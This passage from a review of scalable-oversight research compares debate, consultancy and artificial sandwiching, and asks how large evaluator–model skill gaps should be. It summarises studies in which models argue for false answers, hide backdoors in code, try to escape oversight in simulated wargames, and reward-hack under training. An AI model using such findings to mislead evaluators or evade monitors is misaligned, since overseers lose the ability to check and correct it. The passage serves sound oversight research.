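Consultancy corrected slightly more of the wrong answers than debate did, but it also talked people out of 44% of their right answers. The consultants were about equally persuasive whether or not they were arguing for the truth, and they raised people's confidence more than the debates did. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which language models were also equally persuasive for true and false claims when people were unsure. False claims were relatively less persuasive only to people who were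 already confident of the truth, which evaluators from outside a field seldom will be.

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% probably overstates the benefit of debate. The final score is not clearly better than guessing, because 92 people flipping coins would do at least as well about 9% of the time. The group also started unusually low. In two of the other experiments, another 232 people read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Across all 324 people, the score rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The gain is ten points instead of 16, but the final score is clearly better than guessing.

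It is harder to judge how much weaker these people were than the model. In an appendix, Carro and colleagues give three kinds of evidence for a gap: the human evaluators were not experts in the topics, the model evaluators ranked below Claude Opus 4.5 on general benchmarks, and the researchers measured every evaluator's accuracy before the debate. They argue that benchmarks capture a broader difference in ability than the one created by hiding a text. But a general ranking doesn't show who knows more about mirror life, and the researchers did not vary the size of the gap.

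They also did not report how accurate Opus 4.5 was on the questions, reasoning that a debater needs other abilities too, such as arguing persuasively for something it knows is false. This is true, but without that figure there is no model-alone baseline. Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model, was right about 85% of the time before seeing any debate. Opus 4.5 would very likely have done at least as well, so people who asked it for the answer would have been far more accurate than people who judged its debates. The debates made people's beliefs more accurate than they were at the start, but people still did not learn most of what the model knew.

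The questions also limit what the experiment can show. One was whether Frontier, a supercomputer, was the first public machine to reach exascale speed (a billion billion calculations per second) or only petascale speed, which is a thousand times slower. A layperson could settle this in a minute with a search engine. The participants were outsiders to the field, but they mainly lacked a fact that the researchers had told them not to look up. They were therefore in much the same position as an evaluator who can't see a story. Carro and colleagues accept that their task is structurally simple, and no specialist had checked the statements. GPQA's "Google-proof" questions would be a harder test.

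Outsiders also bring their own beliefs. The evaluators in Michael and colleagues' experiment had none to defend, because the story was fiction and hidden from them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) deliberately recruited both people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and people sceptical of the scientific consensus. They collected 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. Each participant completed several, and the average number per person implies that only about 50 people judged debates and 70 judged consultancies.

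Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy in both groups, but the advantage was greater for people with mainstream views. Among these people, consultancy was also more likely to raise the confidence of someone who was wrong both before and after the session (20.0% of cases, compared with 9.9% for debate). The sceptics, who most needed correcting, changed their beliefs in similar ways under both protocols, so they seem to have benefited less from having a second debater.

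In Carro and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who started with the false general belief about a topic improved most, from 20% to 44%, while those with the true belief rose from 62% to 70%. People who are wrong have more room to improve, and neither rise was statistically significant on its own. The difference in topics could also explain the contrast. Few people care much whether anyone has made mirror molecules, whereas most people lived through the pandemic and had already heard many of the arguments. If so, an experiment on an obscure topic will make debate look more effective than it would be on a question that evaluators care about.

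### Substituting a weaker model

Experiments with people are slow. A single judgment can take tens of minutes, preparing the experiment takes weeks, and researchers may have to start again whenever they change the protocol. In artificial sandwiching, a weaker language model replaces the human evaluator, so trying a new protocol can take only hours. The evaluator may be a smaller model, or one that can read only a few pages at once and has to question another model about a long document.

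The problem with this method is that if the two models differ only in capability, and neither has any reason to mislead the other, the weaker model's best strategy is to defer to the stronger one. To avoid this, researchers have to create a conflict between the models. In debate, they do so by telling one debater to defend a false answer, but many other protocols have no such opponent.

For those protocols, researchers could make the stronger model unreliable. In chess, a weak player might consult a strong program that suggests a random move one time in ten. The player has to use the program's advice without knowing which moves to ignore. But random blunders are fairly easy to notice, so a program that chooses moves that look sound to a weak player but lose the game would be a much better stand-in for a deceptive model.

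Artificial sandwiching also leaves out the part of oversight in which a model has to find out what a person wants. Researchers can give the weaker model a goal in its instructions, as Zhou and colleagues did with their simulated website users. But that goal is already written down, whereas people often discover what they want only when they see an option they dislike.

Carro and colleagues had eight language models, as well as people, judge their debates. None of the models in the table was instructed to hold a particular belief.

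| Evaluator | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. The three smallest models all did worse after the debate, largely because they tended to believe whichever side they read first. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83% and 42%. A layperson who knows no biology doesn't normally decide like this, so a protocol designed to fix these models' weakness as evaluators might not help people.

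The larger models, by contrast, already answered most questions correctly, so a debate could do little to improve their accuracy. To create evaluators that were wrong, the researchers instructed models to adopt the false general belief about each topic. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%, a smaller gain than the rise from 20% to 44% among people who really held the false belief.

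However, following such an instruction does not make a model ignorant. Claude's instructions were to answer from an assigned point of view and also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. When it kept to the false answer, it may have been unconvinced or staying in character.

Models mostly did not gain from debate as people did, but these results do not show why. The people started with less knowledge and so had more to gain, and the instructed models were pretending. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the evaluator lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief. This would explain why Khan and colleagues' model evaluators improved so much when the stories were hidden from them, since they could not have learned what the stories said in training unless they had seen the text. It does not explain why people with false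 beliefs improved.

Artificial sandwiching is still useful for finding faults in a protocol before anyone pays participants. For example, if a model evaluator always picks the longer argument, researchers can add a word limit, as Khan and colleagues did. But a change that raises a model evaluator's accuracy needs a separate test with people, because it may only correct a habit that people don't have.

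### What each method takes away

An evaluator may lack facts, concepts, practised procedures or a sense of what is normal in the field. The table shows which of these each method removes. Experiments with outsiders have two rows because what outsiders lack depends as much on the questions as on the people.

| Method | Facts | Concepts | Procedures | Sense of what is normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
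| Hidden text | Missing | Intact | Intact | Intact |
| Limited time | Partly missing | Intact | Intact, but too slow | Intact |
| Outsiders, simple factual questions | Missing | Hardly needed | Hardly needed | Partly missing |
| Outsiders, specialist problems | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Weaker model | Partly missing | Varies | Varies | Unknown |

An evaluator who can't see a story still knows how people behave, what a motive is and how a plot usually develops, so they can interpret the right passage as well as anyone once a debater quotes it. An outsider judging a surgical case needs more than the right passage. The outsiders in Carro and colleagues' experiment fall between these two cases. They could choose between two claims about a supercomputer's speed without understanding how it works, although someone familiar with the field might have noticed that one claim sounded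 wrong.

The entries for weaker models are uncertain because a model's knowledge doesn't develop in the same order as a student's. A small model may define a femoral hernia correctly but fail to follow a two-step argument about one. It may also have been trained on more text about surgery than any layperson has read. Researchers who want to know what such an evaluator lacks have to test each component separately, because a low overall score could have several causes.

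A system that exceeds every expert would certainly know more facts than its supervisors, but factual knowledge is the easiest part of its advantage to share, because a debater can quote a source and an evaluator can check it. The other three components are harder to share. Suppose a system has learned from a hundred million scans and sees early signs of cancer in one that every radiologist would call healthy. The radiologists can look at the same pixels for as long as they like, and a debater can mark the spot. But no textbook describes the pattern, and the radiologists have not seen enough cases to know whether it is unusual. They are in much the same position as the layperson who could not judge the patient's pulse.

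The system might also use a concept that no human has thought of. If people can understand the concept from an explanation, they might learn it from a debate, and experiments with outsiders on specialist problems could test how well people learn from debates. Experiments with hidden stories can't test this, because the evaluators already have every concept they need. Even a good explanation may not be enough to teach a procedure that takes practice, such as riding a bicycle.

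Researchers can separate facts from the other components by giving evaluators the facts in advance. In an experiment on surgical cases, one group of laypeople would get the relevant textbook pages, a second would get a debate, and a third would get both. If the pages alone helped as much as the debate, the debate was probably just delivering facts. If people with the pages still did better with a debate, the debate gave them something beyond the facts. Kenton and colleagues used part of this design when they tested GPQA twice, once with an expert's explanation that only the debaters could see and once with no explanation for anyone. A third version that gave the evaluator the facts from the explanation but not its reasoning would show how much of the remaining difficulty a debate can overcome.

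## How large the skill gap should be

After choosing how to make evaluators weaker than the model, researchers have to decide how much weaker. If the skill gap is very small, the evaluators can do most of the task without help. If it is very large, they may not be able to follow even a clear and honest argument. A protocol that works at one skill gap might fail at a slightly larger one.

### The threshold conjecture

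In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell conjecture that debate works only for evaluators above some threshold of ability, because they see debate as amplifying whatever judgement the evaluator already has. Suppose an evaluator has a bias but will set it aside when someone points it out. An honest debater can then win by pointing it out, so debate makes the evaluator more accurate. But if the evaluator is happy to have the bias confirmed, debaters win by confirming it, and debate makes the verdicts worse.

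Combining independent evaluators by majority vote raises accuracy if each is right more than 50% of the time and lowers it if each is right less often than that. With 11 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, but this falls to about 25% if each voter is right only 40% of the time.

Irving and Askell doubted that a single, sharp threshold of ability separates where debate works from where it fails. The threshold might vary between questions, and debate might neither clearly work nor clearly fail over a wide range of abilities. They also did not know which side of any threshold people are on.

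An experiment with evaluators at a single skill level can't show whether there is a threshold or where it is. If debate raises one group's accuracy from 50% to 60%, the group could be barely above the threshold or far above it, or there could be no threshold. Researchers need several groups that differ in skill, ideally including one whose accuracy debate lowers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had one model debate in front of people and eight other models, but those evaluators differed in much more than skill.

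Even with several groups, a threshold could be hard to see. If it varies between questions, evaluators will cross it on more and more questions as they improve, and their average accuracy will rise smoothly. Researchers would have to look at each type of question separately to find a sudden change.

### Elo ratings for overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with the skill of both sides. They had language models play games in which one side, the overseer, tries to catch or stop an opponent that wants to escape oversight. Each model received two Elo ratings, one for overseeing and one for evading oversight, because a model can be much better at one than at the other. Elo ratings come from chess, and like the Rasch model they turn a difference between two numbers into a probability:

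P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

| Opponent's lead | Calculation | Overseer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1 / (1 + 1) | 50% |
| 200 points | 1 / (1 + 3.16) | 24% |
| 400 points | 1 / (1 + 10) | 9% |

These ratings are for one game, but developers usually know only how capable a model is in general. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. They modelled skill at each game as a curve with three parts. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play properly and its skill stays at a floor. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line until it reaches a ceiling, where more general ability no longer helps.

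The first test of the curve used a counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their results showed a floor, a slope and a ceiling. The ceiling exists because a model that has found the winning strategy can't improve any further.

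The slope determines how much a general advantage is worth in a particular game. Suppose an overseer and an opponent both have general ratings of 1,000 and ratings of 1,000 in some game. A new opponent has a general rating of 1,400, which is 400 points above the overseer's. If skill at evading oversight rises by half a point for every general point, the new opponent's rating in the game is 1,200, and the overseer wins 24% of the time. If it rises by one and a half points, the rating is 1,600, and the overseer wins only 3% of the time.

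### What happens at a gap of 400 points

Engels and colleagues applied this method to four games and estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 general points stronger than the first overseer.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of five, find the one secret enemy among them | 13.5% |
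| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and supervises the next. The chain works only if every step succeeds. Whether it does better than a single step depends on the game. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for both sides, and the two sides are evenly matched when their general ability is equal. A single step of 400 points then succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps of 200 points succeed 0.24 × 0.24 = 6% of the time. If the rules give the overseer a head start of 400 points, a single step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps succeed 0.76 × 0.76 = 58% of the time. Engels and colleagues used the number of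 steps that gave the best result for each game.

Debate has the highest figure largely because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so a success rate of 51.7% is hardly better than guessing. Engels and colleagues say that random players almost never win the other three games, but this doesn't seem true of Mafia. If the group threw out one player at random each day, it would find the enemy in about 38% of games, or 47% if the enemy removes someone before the first vote. The estimate of 13.5% is well below both figures. Either a strong enemy can turn the discussion against the group, or the straight line used for the estimate keeps falling where real performance would level off.

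The slopes explain some of the other differences. In Debate, judges improved with general ability, while debaters did not become better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, stronger models improved much more at hiding flaws than at finding them. They did better at hiding flaws mainly because more of their flaws worked as intended. Among the flaws that worked, those from stronger models were no more likely to escape notice than those from weaker models.

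In Wargames, the overseer's rating rose with its general ability, but the escaping model's rating hardly depended on its own. The low success rate of 9.4% is therefore probably due more to the rules of the game than to the 400-point skill gap. An experimenter who saw only that rate might conclude that the gap was too large, even though an overseer equal to its opponent might have done almost as badly.

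All four estimates also go beyond the data. The 14 models had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points. To reach 400, Engels and colleagues extended their fitted lines and assumed that neither side would hit a ceiling. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, which is now far out of date. The most useful result for choosing an experiment is that the slopes differ so much that a safe gap in one domain may be far too large in another.

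### When weaker evaluators gain from debate

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the gap in general skill between a model and its evaluator is a poor guide to whether a protocol will help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. Another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was correct.

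The comparison was a consultancy in which the proposer argued for its own solution without a critic. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points the critic added to the evaluator's score. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so an evaluator can't do well by approving everything.

| Debater and evaluator | Task | Debater alone | Evaluator alone | Gain from debate |
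|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |

The two smallest gaps in the table are almost identical, at 8.7 and 8.5 percentage points. Debate made no clear difference with the first of these pairs but produced a gain of 14 points with the second, though this fell to 7.3 when the researchers gave the evaluator simpler instructions. Where debate helped, it did so mostly by stopping evaluators from approving wrong solutions.

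Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the evaluator at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the debater was better at solving the problems, but the critic was only about as good as the evaluator at judging solutions, so it could do little to improve the evaluator's judgments.

The successful evaluators also checked the critic's claims, while the others tended to summarise them. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic and in 16% to 31% with one. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so we can't tell from this experiment whether either would have been enough alone. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. But researchers can measure both conditions in a short pilot, and they would probably learn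 more from that than from comparing how many problems each model can solve.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, asked whether very weak evaluators should judge debates at all. In their protocol, two models that start with different answers try to find the exact point on which they disagree, and either may change its answer. The evaluator sees the discussion and gives a verdict. On GPQA and two other sets of expert-level questions, evaluators were right 62.1% of the time with this protocol and 49.2% with debate. Since one of the two starting answers was correct, evaluators judging debates did about as well as they would have by guessing.

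They also proved that there is a level of evaluator ability below which their protocol does at least as well as debate, provided the advisers' confidence is a good guide to whether they are right. A simplified version of their formula shows why. Let q be the chance that the evaluator picks the right answer when the advisers disagree:

accuracy with debate = q

accuracy with resolution = P(advisers agree on the right answer) + P(advisers still disagree) × q

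Suppose the advisers agree on the right answer in 50% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 20% and still disagree in 30%. An evaluator who can only guess (q = 0.5) is right 50% of the time with debate and 50 + 0.3 × 50 = 65% with resolution. A strong evaluator (q = 0.9) is right 90% of the time with debate but only 77% with resolution. The two protocols are equally accurate when q is 50 / 70 ≈ 0.71, which is also the share of the advisers' agreements that are correct. Evaluators below this level are right more often with resolution.

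However, Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are trying to find the truth. In most sandwiching experiments, one adviser is trying to mislead the evaluator and has no reason to concede, so asking the advisers to cooperate won't help an evaluator who is too weak to judge their debate.

More rounds may make up for part of a skill gap. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained debaters on a judge model's verdicts. Training with a weakened judge and an extra rebuttal turn led to nearly the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and no rebuttal. In these two setups, the judges' verdicts became less reliable at a similar rate as training continued, but the weakened judge was less reliable from the start. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but they did not train their debaters on the verdicts. Experiments with untrained debaters may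 therefore underestimate the value of longer debates for weak evaluators.

### Chess and lying advisers

To compare skill gaps of different sizes, researchers need a domain where they can measure skill on one scale. Chess has such a scale, which extends beyond human ability, and an engine can supply the correct answers. According to *Playing Chess With the Devil*, even engines on laptops have ratings well above 3,100, while the best humans struggle to reach 2,900. By the Elo formula, a human rated 200 points below an engine would score 24% against it, counting a draw as half a win. This figure is rough because engines and people earn their ratings mostly against separate pools of opponents.

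Members of an online forum have played two informal games of "deception chess". In each, a weak player played a computer and discussed the moves with three stronger players. One of these advisers was honest, and the other two secretly wanted the weak player to lose. The ratings for the first game are rough estimates on the US Chess Federation's scale.

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
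| Player | 800–900 | Beginner, no rating |
| Advisers | 1,500–1,600 | About 1,900 on Chess.com |
| Computer opponent | 1,200–1,300 | Officially 1,400, probably weaker |
| Result | Won | Lost |
| Player's opinion of the advisers | 70% sure that a liar was honest | Suspected both liars, the second only after learning there were two |

The first player was about 400 points weaker than the computer, which gave an expected score of 9% without help. The advisers were about 300 points stronger than the computer, which gave them an expected score of 85%. The win therefore suggests that the advice helped, but not that the player knew whom to trust. The liars recommended mostly good moves in the first half of the game to gain trust. When the player had to choose between two queen moves, a liar argued for the better one and the honest adviser for the worse one.

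The second player was sure that one adviser was lying. Near the end, with time running out, that adviser suggested capturing a rook. The honest adviser called the move a horrible blunder, but the player made it anyway and lost the queen. So knowing which adviser is lying is not enough if the evaluator has no time to act on it.

After the second game, the organiser worried that the liars had gained an advantage because the skill gap was larger. The advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they argued from general principles, which a liar can do as easily as an honest adviser. But the beginner also had trouble with chess notation and had thought there was only one liar. Some forum members considered this confusion a flaw in the experiment. Others replied that the confusion belonged in the test, because experts who advise much weaker people always have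 to prevent such mistakes. The results can't show what effect the gap had, because there was only one game at each gap and the games differed in many other ways.

A whole game is also an inefficient test, because it takes hours to produce one win or loss, while judging a single position is much quicker. Another forum member wrote both sides of two such debates. In one, a player rated about 1,450 on Chess.com questioned both advisers at length and became 75% confident in the liar. The engine evaluated the honest adviser's move at +2 pawns and the liar's at −2. The player said they would never have found the reply that refuted the liar's move. In the other debate, both moves were good, and a player rated 2,100 preferred the slightly weaker one. Researchers should therefore use positions in which the engine's evaluations of the two moves differ widely.

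Experimenters also need to limit how long the advisers can talk. With unlimited time, the advisers could play the position out against each other, and a dishonest adviser could win only by finding good moves. The player could then copy the winner's moves without understanding them. People can't test a decision this way when it has to be right the first time.

### A grid of evaluators and models

A better experiment would combine several levels of evaluator with several strengths of adviser. Researchers could recruit chess players with ratings of about 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000, and have each choose between two moves after a debate. They could vary the advisers' strength by giving language models access to engines of different ratings. Each cell in this grid of invented results shows how many percentage points debate adds to the evaluators' unaided accuracy. The blank cells are combinations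 in which the advisers would be no stronger than the evaluators.

| Evaluators' rating | Advisers 1,600 | Advisers 2,000 | Advisers 2,400 | Advisers 2,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | −2 | −6 | −9 | −12 |
| 1,200 | +6 | +3 | −1 | −5 |
| 1,600 | | +10 | +7 | +4 |
| 2,000 | | | +11 | +9 |

Each column tests the threshold conjecture for advisers of one strength. With advisers rated 2,400, debate harms the two weaker groups of evaluators and helps the two stronger ones. If the effect changes steadily between evaluator ratings of 1,200 and 1,600, it crosses zero at about 1,250. The same calculation gives thresholds of about 900, 1,070 and 1,420 for the other three columns, from left to right, so evaluators have to be stronger for debate to help when their advisers are stronger.

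The rows show how the results change as the models improve and the people stay the same. For evaluators rated 1,200, a six-point benefit becomes a five-point loss. Researchers who tested this group only with the weakest advisers would have reported that debate works.

Cells on the same diagonal have the same skill gap, but their results can differ. In the four cells with a gap of 800 points, the results rise from −2 to +3, +7 and +9 as the evaluators become stronger, so the gap alone does not determine the result. In this example, experiments with beginners and with strong players would give results of opposite sign at the same gap. A paper that reported only the gap would therefore leave out essential information about the evaluators' skill.

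A grid like this is expensive because it needs about 6,000 judgments. It has 13 combinations of evaluators and advisers, plus four groups who choose without help, and each needs 350 judgments to detect a rise from 60% to 70%. Even then, each cell has a standard error of nearly four percentage points, so the small effects in the middle of the grid could be due to chance. Each estimated threshold has a standard error of more than 100 rating points. Researchers with less money could test only the three corners that are not blank and cells near the point where the effect changes sign. They should include at least one gap at which the protocol fails, because otherwise the results would not show the protocol's limit.

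Estimates are fairly reliable between tested cells but not beyond the edge of the grid. The four thresholds lie almost on a straight line, rising by about 175 points for every 400 points of adviser strength. If that line continued, the best humans, rated about 2,900, would stay above the threshold until advisers reached about 6,200. No existing engine is close to that rating, and the grid provides no evidence that the line would stay straight that far. Stronger advisers might find arguments that no human can follow, and the threshold would then pass 2,900 at a much lower adviser rating.

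Researchers can test a trend by leaving out the strongest advisers, predicting their results from those of the other advisers, and comparing the prediction with the real results. In the invented grid, the first three thresholds predict the fourth almost exactly. With real data, a failed prediction would be a strong warning against extrapolating. A successful one would support extending the trend by one more step of 400 points, to advisers rated 3,200, but reaching 6,200 would take more than eight such steps.

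## Telling oversight apart from deference

Evaluators can give accurate verdicts without checking the model they consult, if that model is usually right. This can happen at any skill gap, and overall accuracy doesn't reveal it. The experiment by Bowman and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell afterwards whether people checked a model or just relied on it.

### The experiment by Bowman and colleagues

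The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited ten people for Bowman and colleagues. Five answered questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions on subjects from school to professional level. The other five answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words, which would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. They had five minutes for each question. Every question had four options. Participants first answered 100 questions while chatting with a language model, then a different 100 without it.

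Without the model, one person in each group did far better than the rest. One scored 84% on the exam questions, where the other four averaged 57%, and one scored 89% on timed reading, where the others averaged 49%. Both also outscored the model. Bowman and colleagues believed that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading, and left both out of the results. Differences this large over 100 questions are not due to luck, and someone who outperforms the model can't represent a less capable supervisor. But excluding them also removed the people the model was least likely to help, as the researchers acknowledged.

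| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The best method had the model write out its reasoning 20 times and answer from the version that another model rated highest. Even with this method, the exam questions only just qualify as a sandwiching domain, because a confidence-weighted vote among the four unaided people scored 66.0%.

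The gap recovered depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 18.2 / 32.8 = 0.55 | 28.2 / 44.9 = 0.63 |
| Model, best method | 9.8 / 24.4 = 0.40 | 9.9 / 26.6 = 0.37 |

People with the model therefore closed more than half of the gap between their own unaided accuracy and that of experts, and about two-fifths of the gap between the model and experts. These figures are rough. The expert score for the exam questions is a guess by the makers of the test set, and the one for reading comes from teams with no time limit. The researchers scored the model on the full sets, but people answered only 100 questions in each condition, which leaves a standard error of up to four percentage points. The ten-point lead of people with the model over the model alone is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

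The model made people more confident as well as more accurate. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54%, slightly below their accuracy, to 80%, slightly above it. Calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, doubled from 6 to 12 points on the exam questions but fell from 17 to 7 on timed reading. When the four people's combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

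One of the published conversations shows how a careful participant could still go wrong. The question was which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 psychology experiment. The participant asked about two of the options separately, restarting the conversation each time so that the model could not simply repeat itself. The model named democratic leadership as the most productive style in one reply and "participative" leadership in the other. But both replies made the same mistake of ranking authoritarian leadership, the correct answer, lower, so comparing them could not expose it, and the participant chose democratic leadership.

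### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations to find out where the improvement came from. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and did best when they sent none. The difference was larger in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model (3.6 messages compared with 5.8). On timed reading, conversation length made no difference.

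The pattern fits participants answering what they know and deferring on the rest, but it doesn't prove that they did. Participants who checked carefully would also ask more about hard questions and get more of those wrong.

With this strategy, a person who knows 40% of the answers scores 82% if the model is right 70% of the time. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same person scores

40% + 60% × 95% = 97%

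The person beats both models without checking any of their answers. The final answers are wrong 18% of the time with the weaker model and 3% with the stronger one, and all of these are model errors that the person accepted. The person's contribution shrinks from 12 percentage points to two as the model improves, because the model leaves fewer questions for the person to get right.

The calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and those they don't. This is unlikely, because questions that are easy for the person tend to be easy for the model too. The strategy's advantage over the model equals the share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. If the person knows 40% of the questions and the weaker model is right on 90% of those, the advantage is 40% × 10% = 4 percentage points. If the model is right on all of them, the strategy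 does no better than copying the model.

A similar calculation fits the exam results surprisingly well. With four options, someone who guesses is right 25% of the time, so unaided accuracy of 57.2% suggests that people knew about 43% of the answers:

share known = (57.2 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 43%

predicted accuracy = 43 + 57 × 0.572 = 75.6%

The actual figure was 75.4%. For timed reading, the prediction is 72.0% and the actual figure was 76.8%. The close match may be a coincidence, since using the model's best scores raises the predictions to 80.4% and 77.3%. But it shows that the result on the exam questions could have occurred even if nobody caught the model in a mistake.

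The gain from voting is another clue to whether people are deferring to the model. If people copy the same model, they make the same mistakes, so combining their answers improves accuracy little. On the exam questions, voting added 8.8 points to the accuracy of unaided people but only 2.6 points when they had the model. On timed reading, it added 1.4 points without the model and 9.2 with it.

People therefore seem to have worked more independently on timed reading, where they could also check the model. Several asked it to quote the passage that contained the answer, then searched the story for the quotation. This is real oversight, but it is only possible when the evaluator has access to the evidence.

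### Questions that evaluators can't answer alone

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments using two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They chose the questions so that few participants would know the answers.

In the first experiment, the 192 participants were right 71% of the time after talking to the model, GPT-3.5. Since the model had originally answered 75% of the questions correctly, they would have done better by copying those answers. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both options scored 73%, and those who did not scored 69%.

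The overall scores hide some successful oversight. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations to find out how.

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Participant exposed a contradiction or worked out the answer from several replies | 40 |
| Model changed its mind and supported the right answer | 20 |
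| Participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
| Participant apparently chose the opposite of what they intended | 4 |
| Participant already knew the answer or asked someone else | 2 |

People therefore caught the model's mistake by questioning it in 40 of 192 cases, or 21%. They mostly succeeded because the model contradicted itself, which neither a model with consistent false beliefs nor a competent liar would do.

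The second experiment gave people internet access and much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each option, read an answer from GPT-4 and revised their estimates. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final estimate. The researchers told them that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

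The suggestions did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who did not. Experts who reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

Reading GPT-4's answer made people more confident in it, and their own research then made them more confident still, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so they could partly tell right answers from wrong ones.

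Some increase in confidence is reasonable for a person who looks for a mistake and finds none. Suppose someone thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right, which is odds of 3 to 1. If research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one, finding nothing should raise the odds to 3 / 0.7 = 4.3, or 81%. But confidence falls to zero whenever the research does expose a mistake, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall:

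0.7 × 81% + 0.3 × 0% = 57%

In the experiment, participants' confidence rose. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. One participant looked up each of the suggested points, found that the results agreed with the AI system and took this as support for its answer, though the points of agreement may not have distinguished the two options. Another participant could not understand the legal material and chose the model's answer because the model was right more often than not. This is closer to automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. What people found online may also have been misleading to a layperson, in which case even an unbiased reader might have become more confident.

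Results from a small comparison group suggest that GPT-4's answers strongly influenced the people who saw them. Ten people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and scored 73% on average, almost the same as everyone else. But their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with four for people who saw the answers but no suggestions. Anyone who always copied GPT-4 would have scored exactly 75%, so widespread deference would produce scores close to 75%. The best two people in the comparison group scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who saw GPT-4's answers. However, the researchers did not assign people to this group at random, and ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers held anyone back.

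Recchia and colleagues caution that their negative results apply only to these simple protocols and two-option questions, and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. They did not test multi-round debate. They also think confirmation bias may be weaker when the answers are easier to evaluate, for example because the evaluators are experts.

### Help that leaves the verdict to the evaluator

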